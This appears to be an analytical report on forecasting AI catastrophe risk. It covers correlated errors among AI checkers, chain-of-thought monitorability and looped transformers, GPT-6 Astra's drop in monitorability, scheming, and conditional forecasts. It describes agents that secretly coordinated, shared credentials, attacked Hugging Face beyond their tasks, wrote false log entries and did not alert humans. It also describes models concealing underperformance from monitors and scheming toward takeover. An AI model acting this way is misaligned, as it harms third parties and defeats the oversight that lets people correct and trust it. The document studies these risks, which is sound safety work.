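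In his answer on the chokepoint, he treats the spread of AGI to ordinary hardware as a fact that any policy must accept, but Hyperon would help cause that spread. If AGI would otherwise need giant computing centres, Hyperon's success would remove a means of control that governments could have used.

None of the three proposals includes a probability of catastrophe. Goertzel ranks an open, readable network as safer than either a secretive company or many freely copied black-box models. Kaplan calls his design the safest, and Drexler argues that services would be easier to manage than a unified agent. Each of these claims is consistent with a fall in risk from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 0.1%.

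Drexler limits each system's task, while Kaplan expects his network to be more intelligent than any of its members, so the limits on each agent do not limit the network as a whole. A harmful project can also consist of steps that look harmless to the agents carrying them out.

### When checkers fail together

Suppose three checkers review every action an AI system proposes, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given dangerous action is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

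Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a kind of danger missing from their shared training data. All three then fail together on 0.5% of dangerous actions. The other misses are still independent and add about 0.01%, so the total is 0.51%, about forty times the rate when all misses were independent. The panel now misses about a tenth as many dangerous actions as a single checker, rather than one four-hundredth as many.

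A fourth checker of the same kind would lower the figure only to 0.50%. Keeping three checkers but reducing the shared part from a tenth of the misses to a hundredth would lower it to 0.06%. This problem can arise even when the checkers' misses are weakly correlated. In the original example, the correlation between two checkers' misses is about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always miss the same actions.

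Agents built on the same model are especially likely to fail for the same reasons, because they all have the same flaws from training. This also applies to the ten copies that might vote on a language agent's plan. Telling one copy to write a plan and another to audit it changes their instructions but does not remove those flaws.

The agents in Goertzel's network could share a different source of error. They would all draw on one continually updated model of the world, which is supposed to help make a private copy less useful. A false entry in that model could mislead all of them.

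### How independent are different models?

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or a base architecture, and also between more accurate models that shared neither.

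Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli summarises the panel by the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

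effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Some of the items are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most people is not always mistaken. Still, differences in difficulty explained at most 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on these items.

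Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent, but it was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one judge.

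*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably exaggerate how much the models' flaws overlap, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper suggests that the models converge because they learn from much of the same text, receive similar training on human feedback, and are all transformers.

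These experiments measured ordinary mistakes on sentences, forecasts and chatbot answers. An agent trying to get a dangerous action past a panel of checkers would look for cases they all miss, so the checkers' failures might overlap more than these correlations suggest.

### The Hugging Face incident

Agents can also fail together because they communicate. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work in isolation. The evaluation organisation METR later investigated on site at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

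Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Some agents coordinated the work of others, and some accepted almost certain failure at their own tasks to get information for the group. METR judges that together they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

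More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the main message board for at least four hours joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Agents did occasionally restrain one another. When one asked the group whether it should email a researcher to get access to some data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

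About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on July 6. Agents that started work on July 7 had created two new boards by the evening of July 8, and the agent that set up the more popular one did not know about the other. Creating message boards looks like a shared tendency of the model, though the agents also had similar tasks and tools. Training is another possible cause. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose.

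### What one incident can show

The incident shows that agents can work together even when they are given separate tasks and are meant to be isolated, but it does not show how often this would happen. Nearly all of the 700 agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so they are not 700 independent observations. METR also selected agents that had used the board, and most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched did not use it. The conditions were unusual too, because the test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for it, and many tasks were impossible.

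OpenAI's test was also quite unlike the networks that Drexler, Kaplan and Goertzel propose. It had no human members with votes and no agreed division of authority, and some agents ran for days with general-purpose tools instead of providing a service with a narrow task and a short time limit. The failure therefore does not refute any of the three designs, but it weakens some of their assumptions. Kaplan assumes that people can audit the network through which agents cooperate, but the agents in the test made their own network, which an audit of the approved one would have missed. Goertzel wants a public system of identity and reputation. In the test, agents began signing some messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Signatures show who sent a message, which helps a group coordinate whether or not its purpose is good.

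Controlled experiments can separate causes that were mixed together in the incident. *Colosseum* (2026) gives cooperating agents a secret channel and tests whether they collude without being prompted. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offers players in two simulated games a secret tool that gives an unfair advantage, and uses a harmless tool for comparison. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents review each other's work and may agree to approve it whatever its quality. The experiment tests whether such deals continue after the incentive disappears or a new partner arrives. If they do, replacing one bad agent would not be enough to repair a network. The rate of collusion in a game is weak evidence of the rate in a company, but experiments like these can show which conditions make collusion more likely.

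### Diverse models, separated permissions and public records

One way to address shared causes is to use models that differ more. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate. On the main test, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

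Diversity may also become harder to find, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Other kinds of checkers, such as people or simple programs that enforce fixed rules, should share fewer blind spots with a language model. But people often need a model's help to check. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records that included the actions of other copies of the same model. They found no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

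Separating permissions limits the damage even if every agent has the same flaw. For example, one agent might read private data but be unable to send anything out, while another can send messages but never sees the data. This works only if the agents cannot share their access. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent found working login credentials and shared them, and hundreds of others later joined the attack. The agents must also be unable to change the barrier between them, and a flaw in that barrier is another shared cause of failure.

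Keeping agents strictly separate makes a system less capable, especially if its design depends heavily on cooperation. Kaplan and Goertzel both expect superior intelligence to come from agents sharing what they know. Drexler's services could work with less contact, but a person or another system would still have to combine their results, and might need broad access to do so.

Public records would help people discover what a network had done. The messages and logs from July allowed METR to reconstruct much of the incident, but only after the attack was over. The work took six days on site and used about $400,000 in computing credits. At least 7% of the logs METR examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These entries were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no case in which an agent managed to change the authoritative record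 afterwards.

A blockchain mainly prevents people or programs from changing old entries. The agents tried to change old entries and apparently failed, even without a blockchain in place. A blockchain would not stop an agent from writing a false entry. Goertzel's stronger safeguard is that people could read the logical steps by which Hyperon reaches its decisions. That would help only if those steps determine what the system does, including behaviour that comes from neural networks. Similarly, reading a language agent's written plans would help only if those plans determine what the agent does.

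## What tests on existing systems show, and whether the results carry over

Several of the designs discussed so far are safer only if people can find out what a model is doing by reading what it writes. Researchers can test this on existing models, which makes it the best available case of a design choice that might affect risk. The tests compare models that reason in readable text with models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which researchers call *latent reasoning* or *neuralese*.

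A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working out an answer. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can tell from that text what the model is doing or intends to do. The reader is usually another model, called a monitor, because people cannot read the millions of pages that thousands of agents produce.

### Why a text bottleneck exposes reasoning

Each pass through a transformer's stack of layers produces one *token*, a word or part of a word, which the model adds to the text before it starts again at the bottom layer. Inside the network, information can move from earlier tokens to later ones, but only upwards through the layers. A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom only through the text the model writes.

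Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes a hypothetical harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing to work out. A model with 100 layers would need ten passes and would have to pass partial results through the text nine times. A model with 200 layers would need five passes and would have to do this four times. A model with 1,000 layers could finish the plan before writing anything.

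Each token also carries little information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the internal state that produced it consists of thousands of numbers. Long reasoning therefore tends to take many tokens, which gives a monitor more to read.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases a general argument for safety on the transformer's structure. The paper has about forty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It argues that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on any sufficiently hard task, and that people can by default understand what it writes. The need to write follows from the architecture, but whether people can understand the writing depends on training. Models learn from human writing and so tend to use words in the ordinary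 way, but nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving them private meanings.

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done without text. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, when a model cannot do the task otherwise, from the *propensity* to do so, which further training could remove. Monitoring is much more reliable when the model needs the text. They think that many of the most serious things an AI system might do, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of a company's computers unnoticed, would take enough planning to require text. But they leave this open, partly because people may come to trust AI systems with decisions where a system could do great harm without much reasoning. Even on a hard task, the written part of the reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

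### What looping changes, and why developers want it

Engineers can loosen the bottleneck by sending the output of a later layer back to an earlier one before the model writes the next token. This technique is called *recurrent depth*, and a network that uses it is a *looped transformer*. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network in which the data go through layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. This network does as much processing between tokens as an ordinary network with eight layers, so a little looping allows no more hidden reasoning than a deeper network would.

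With unlimited looping, by contrast, the model could finish a long calculation without writing any of it down. The intermediate steps would exist only as lists of thousands of numbers, and methods for interpreting such numbers are still at an early stage.

Developers want looping because it can make models cheaper or more capable. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while needing less memory. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Running one layer twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two layers once, so savings that large presumably come from using a smaller network or writing less text. Looping also hides some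 of the reasoning, which makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it.

Looping has limits too. Repeating a layer doesn't provide the extra room for knowledge that a new layer would. Extra processing for each token also leaves less computing power for generating more tokens. Training is perhaps the biggest obstacle. As Astral Codex Ten points out, models learn to reason in text partly by reading how people reason, and there is no comparable collection of latent reasoning to train them on.

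Korbak and colleagues cite two studies that made latent reasoning work on a small scale. Hao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to use its internal state in place of written steps. Compared with a version that wrote out its steps, it did better on a logic task that involved searching through many possibilities, but worse on school mathematics. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model that could repeat a block of layers a variable number of times, and its answers improved with more repetitions. Both studies mainly measured what the models could do, so they show that latent reasoning is possible but not how much a monitor would miss.

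### How well monitors do

Models that misbehave in tests often state their intent in their written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues give examples such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". A monitor that reads this reasoning can catch misbehaviour that it would miss by watching only the model's actions. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their tendency to do so even when they don't need to.

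One way to measure readability is to have a language model grade chains of thought. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) graded *legibility*, which is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and *coverage*, which is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They checked the grader on chains of thought they had deliberately made worse, then applied it to several leading models on hard problems. The models scored well, but they had no particular reason to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say that developers also need tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

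In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests that measure how often monitors reach the right conclusion. The set contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI. In some tests, researchers make one change to the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor must say whether the change influenced the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must say which steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must predict a property of the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats.

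The score essentially multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72, and one that flags every model as cheating scores zero.

Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to judge. Guan and colleagues also followed two models, o3 and GPT-5.1, through reinforcement learning and found little loss of monitorability on average. But on some tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, their chains of thought became shorter and the monitor did worse.

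### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a much clearer decline in monitorability when it released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives detailed results, including some from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

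| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of competition maths problem, in human working time, that the model solves half the time without writing any reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Follows an instruction about the form or content of its chain of thought, for chains of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
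| Monitor reading only the chain of thought catches deliberate underperformance that the model was told to conceal, on a test of dangerous knowledge (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |
| Solves a hard maths problem in secret without a monitor noticing (OpenAI) | no | no |

Most of the decline on OpenAI's standard tests came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed unrelated to that opinion. Turpin and colleagues found much the same problem with hints in 2023. Monitors that saw everything generally scored lower on Astra than on Sol. Monitors that saw only actions scored higher on Astra, though OpenAI attributes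 part of this to flaws in the tests.

The instructions about the chain of thought are often trivial, such as writing only in lower case. They matter because a model that cannot control how it reasons in text would probably struggle to disguise that reasoning. Sol and earlier models often failed to follow the instructions, which OpenAI had treated as reassuring. Astra still has less control over long stretches of reasoning than short ones.

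The secret maths problems are the most direct test of whether hard tasks force reasoning into the text. OpenAI gave each model ordinary programming work and a maths problem to solve secretly while doing it. Astra could solve the problems, which normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

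This supports the argument from necessity for one kind of task. But as *Astra is hard to monitor* points out, mathematics is unusually hard to do without notes, and the monitor was looking specifically for a secret maths problem. A model carrying out a harmful plan might also be able to use notes that look innocent, and could then write a great deal without revealing their purpose.

AISI's result suggests that fewer tasks now require a model to write out its reasoning. Without doing so, Sol would usually have failed a competition problem that takes a person ten minutes, but such a problem is well within Astra's range. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also did not test whether Astra evades monitors. An independent test that Understanding AI cites also supports this suggestion. Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task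 without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable had an even chance of completing a task, Astra's chance would be about 90%.

A model that is harder to monitor is not necessarily more dangerous, because it may also behave better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour depends on reading the chain of thought. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of Sol's serious violations but only 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean three quarters as many violations, a reduction of 25% rather than 50%. In practice, OpenAI uses monitors that also see the model's actions, and their detection rate might fall much less than this.

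The trend seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found the later GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Did looping cause the decline?

Two days before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, from the Chinese outlet 华尔街见闻, The Information also said this design could hide some or even all of a model's reasoning. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which amounts to confirming that Astra loops some of its layers.

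Astra still writes a chain of thought and depends on it for its hardest tasks, so the test results do not fit the suggestion that all of its reasoning might disappear. AISI could generally understand the text, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases.

Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of processing steps in a row before the model writes a token, with repeated layers counted each time. In the example of the 1,000-layer plan, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 reduces the number of times the plan must go through the text from nine to four. That makes monitoring harder but still possible. But GPT-4 is a model from 2023, and the comparison doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than Sol. If Sol was already nearly as deep as Astra, looping can explain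 very little of the difference between them.

Several of the experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the 2025 position paper, who was then working at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues believed a jump in intelligence had caused the decline, not architecture or direct training pressure on the chain of thought. Raschka (2026) argues similarly in the Chinese translation of *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, goes back over its work less often and so needs less text. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that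 Sol is harder to interpret.

This explanation fits the shorter chains of thought well. It doesn't explain why Astra was still harder to monitor in two environments when the chains were equally long, or why it controls its reasoning so much better than Sol at a given length. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large for capability to be the only cause. It estimates that ordinary progress would have raised AISI's figure from 3.6 minutes to between five and nine minutes, whereas the actual figure was 30.9. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain, because the estimate is rough and Astra may have seen some of the problems before. Even if the gap is real, changes in training data or reinforcement learning could have caused it, just as looping could.

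### What a fair comparison needs

Astra and Sol differ in capability, training and architecture, so comparing them cannot show how much any one of these matters. A fair comparison of readable and hidden reasoning has to meet four conditions.

The models should be equally capable when each can use all its methods of reasoning. Otherwise a shorter chain of thought may only mean that the problems are easier for one model.

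Their training should also match, including the data, the amount of reinforcement learning and what it rewards. Korbak and colleagues list several ways training alone could make a model harder to monitor. Rewarding only correct answers may let the chain of thought drift from ordinary English. Rewarding the chain of thought for being short or inoffensive may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding attractive final answers can indirectly have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answer and the chain of thought.

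The models should differ in only one design feature. To test looping, a developer could train three models on the same data: one with 100 layers, one with 200, and one that runs through its 100 layers twice. If the difficulty of monitoring depends on the number of processing steps between tokens, the second and third should be about equally hard to monitor, and both should be harder than the first. If looping causes some further problem, the third should be the hardest to monitor.

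Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions before they see the results. Otherwise, people can attribute a decline to capability if they expected looping to be harmless, or to the architecture if they feared it. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports finding no one who had predicted so large a drop.

No study described here meets all four conditions. Emmons and colleagues showed that several models wrote readable reasoning, but they did not isolate a difference in architecture. Guan and colleagues followed individual models through training, which is a good way to study the effects of training but not of a different architecture. The comparison of Astra with Sol fails the conditions on capability, training and having a single difference in design. Hao and colleagues came closest, because they trained the same small model to reason in text or in internal states. But the two versions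 were not equally capable, and the study mainly measured accuracy rather than what a monitor could detect.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Developers adopt looping because it makes a model more capable for its size, so researchers who want to compare equally capable models may have to pair a looped model with a larger ordinary one. The two would then differ in size as well as design. Researchers could instead train each design at several sizes and compare the trends, which would be expensive for leading models but feasible for small ones.

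A model that can do far more processing between tokens will not need to write as much, which follows almost directly from how transformers work. The effect of the modest looping in Astra is still unknown. To get from monitorability to the probability of catastrophe, a forecaster must also judge how many disasters a monitor would prevent. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has tried to do this for opaque reasoning.

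### Do results carry over to far more capable systems?

Even a perfect comparison of present models would not show whether the result applies to systems that could overpower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such results largely would not carry over. Every test takes place while people can still switch a system off and correct their mistakes, but at some point a method has to work the first time on a system that people can no longer correct.

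That system will also have options that no earlier system had. A weak system with an aim its makers would disapprove of may do best by cooperating, while a stronger one with the same aim may do best by taking control. The two authors compare training with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy, but modern chemistry let them make sweeteners that supply none. This would have been hard to predict by watching people who had only fruit and honey. Similarly, an AI system's motives might match its developers' wishes only in the kinds of situation that occurred in training.

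This is a good reason not to treat success on present models as proof, but the tests may still provide some information. How much depends on how suddenly systems become impossible to correct, and on whether the motives that would matter then can be detected beforehand. Developers may see some of the failures early if models become more capable in many small steps, each bringing somewhat more opportunity to misbehave, but they may see none if one system gains a decisive advantage within weeks.

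Steven Byrnes, who criticized LeCun's guardrails, has another reason to doubt that the results carry over. He expects the most dangerous AI to be a different kind of system, one that learns more like the human brain. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, which Byrnes thinks also gives them many human habits. A brain-like system would learn from its own experience and choose plans according to a reward signal. People have inborn social drives, such as caring about what others think of them, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that has the same effect. Byrnes expects a brain-like system without such a function to be ruthless. He also thinks it might need so little computing power that it could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

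If Byrnes is right, even excellent results on language models will be of limited use. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that language models will be the decisive systems, with a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, and a 40% chance that a brain-like paradigm will overtake them, with a 30% risk. Her overall estimate is 18%. If new evidence halves her estimate of the risk from language models, the overall figure falls to 15%, only a sixth lower.

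The human brain shows that a learning system of this general kind is possible, but not that anyone is close to building one or that it would displace language models. His argument also applies to present systems to some degree, because as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, language models' behaviour depends less on imitation and more on reward.

Others think that evidence from present systems should change forecasts gradually. The post *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* discusses the worry that a model will *scheme*, or behave well in training in order to gain power later. Models such as the openly available DeepSeek-R1 have learned a lot about how developers train AI, can reason through many steps, and sometimes cheat at their tasks. People who thought about scheming before such models existed might well have expected some of them to plot in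 their chains of thought, but the models do not appear to do this in ordinary training. The post suggests that learning from human writing makes a model unlikely to start plotting while it works on a maths or programming problem.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how much this observation should change someone's estimate. It is the probability of the observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that much more capable language models will scheme. If they will, she thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing signs of it in the reasoning of present models, and so a 40% chance of seeing none. Assume the chance of seeing none is 100% if they won't scheme. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, so her odds fall from 1:1 to 0.4:1, and her probability falls from 50% to 29%. A forecaster whose views are closer to those of Yudkowsky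 and Soares, and who gave only a 10% chance of early signs, would go from 50% to 47%.

Both forecasters have updated correctly. They disagree about how likely early signs were, and the absence of signs can't settle that. Only someone who thought early signs were impossible could leave her estimate unchanged. The first forecaster also has to assume that a scheming model would have written something down. That assumption was reasonable for a model that needed text for any long plan, but it becomes less reasonable as models do more without text. A clean chain of thought from Astra is therefore weaker evidence against scheming than one from DeepSeek-R1.

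An experiment could distinguish between these views by following a series of models whose reasoning stays readable. Developers would vary how capable the models are and how much they learn from reward instead of human writing. Before training each new model, researchers would use the earlier ones to predict how often it would scheme. After training, they would test the prediction by placing the model in a sealed simulation where it seemed to have a real chance of escaping human control.

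If the predictions held as models became more capable, that would favour gradual updating. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the predictions should fail once a model has a real prospect of success, even if it learned mostly from human writing. If Byrnes is right, scheming should become common as reward replaces imitation, perhaps even in fairly weak models. A large rise in scheming with one of these changes but not the other would therefore be evidence for the corresponding argument.

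Good behaviour would be harder to interpret, because a model may recognise the simulation as a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Yudkowsky and Soares could also reply that a simulated opportunity to take over is not a real one. Failed predictions would therefore be strong evidence against relying on present results, while successful ones would be only moderate evidence for doing so.

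## Estimating risk for systems that have not been built

Developers will have to choose between designs before anyone can test the systems that might cause a catastrophe, and results from present models may not carry over to those systems. Some forecasters therefore state how their estimates would change if future AI had a particular property. Others bring together people who disagree and look for questions whose answers would settle the argument. Nuclear engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the reliability of a reactor's parts, and a few researchers want to do something similar for AI.

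### Conditional judgement: the probability of scheming

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a 25% probability that an advanced AI system would behave well in training in order to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the system pursues goals, is somewhat more capable than people and understands that it is in training. It also assumes that developers use ordinary methods, with text prediction followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback on long and varied real-world tasks. The 25% is not a probability of catastrophe, because a scheming system may never get a chance to take power, or people may catch it first.

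Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that so many goals could lead to scheming. Power helps with almost any aim, so a system with nearly any long-term goal might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Far fewer goals would lead a system to do well in training without scheming. But a scheming system also has to work out that behaving well now will bring power later, and keep looking for an opportunity to act. This extra reasoning may make the system worse at its tasks, and training would then tend to remove that reasoning.

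The size of that disadvantage depends partly on the design. Carlsmith suggests that developers could increase it by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in notes that people can read. A network that can reason at length internally, without writing notes, would avoid some of it. He also expects less scheming from models trained on shorter tasks and more from more powerful systems.

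In January 2025 Ryan Greenblatt made this dependence on design explicit in *How will we update about scheming?* He also started from a probability of about 25%, for the first AI systems able to replace top human experts, and asked how it should change with the systems' architecture and training. One property he considers is how much goal-directed reasoning a system can do without writing it down. He expresses the effect of such properties as likelihood ratios. These ratios are his judgements, because there is no set of scheming and honest superhuman systems in which to measure how often each kind reasons this way.

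Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% probability that these systems will scheme, or odds of 1:3. She thinks extensive hidden reasoning is twice as likely if they scheme as if they do not. If she learns that the systems reason this way, her odds double to 2:3, a probability of 40%.

The opposite finding must then lower her estimate. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that the systems will use hidden reasoning, learning that they reason in readable text would lower her estimate to 15%.

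Combining several properties is harder because the evidence they provide can overlap. For example, a developer who does a lot of reinforcement learning may be more likely to use hidden reasoning too. Suppose long reinforcement learning has a likelihood ratio of 2 when she considers it alone, but only 1.2 once she knows about the hidden reasoning. Her estimate should then rise to 44%. Multiplying her odds by 2 for each property would count the shared evidence twice and give odds of 4:3, or 57%.

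A published update of this kind appears in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*. Its author's estimate fell from about 25%, a guess the author might have made in 2022, to about 15%. It concerns the first systems able to make alignment research ten times faster. The odds went from 1:3 to 3:17, so the evidence as a whole had a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. In full:

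1/3 × 0.53 = 0.18, and 0.18 / (1 + 0.18) = 15%

Readable reasoning is only part of the evidence behind this update. The author thinks the arguments would still partly apply if readable chains of thought stopped being important, but that they offer little evidence about vastly superhuman systems. The starting figure is also a reconstruction, and people tend to misremember what they expected once they know how something turned out.

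Nobody can measure the accuracy of these estimates yet, because the systems they describe do not exist. Greenblatt's approach at least lets others check whether he later changes his mind as he said he would. It also separates disagreements about which systems developers will build from disagreements about how dangerous each kind would be.

### What would change forecasters' minds?

One person's likelihood ratios may reflect only that person's outlook. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out what evidence would bring opposing forecasters closer together. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, whom the institute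 found mainly through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which people live comfortably under the permanent control of AI would not count. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates did so because of the political response to GPT-4, not the sceptics' arguments.

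The two groups disagreed even though each could summarise the other's arguments well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, but they differed greatly over what would happen afterwards. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

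The researchers and participants came up with about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, and the participants made forecasts on 37 of them. All but one of the 37 would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the risk they would estimate after one, and the researchers calculated the risk estimate after a "no".

The value of a question is the amount of uncertainty about the catastrophe that a forecaster expects the answer to remove:

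value = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Here p is her present probability of catastrophe, c is the chance of a "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are her probabilities after a "yes" and a "no". The function H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) measures uncertainty. It is zero when x is 0 or 1 and largest when x is 1/2.

In the study's example, a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if it did and fall to 15.7% if it did not. Learning the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, although this was one of the more valuable kinds of question for the concerned group.

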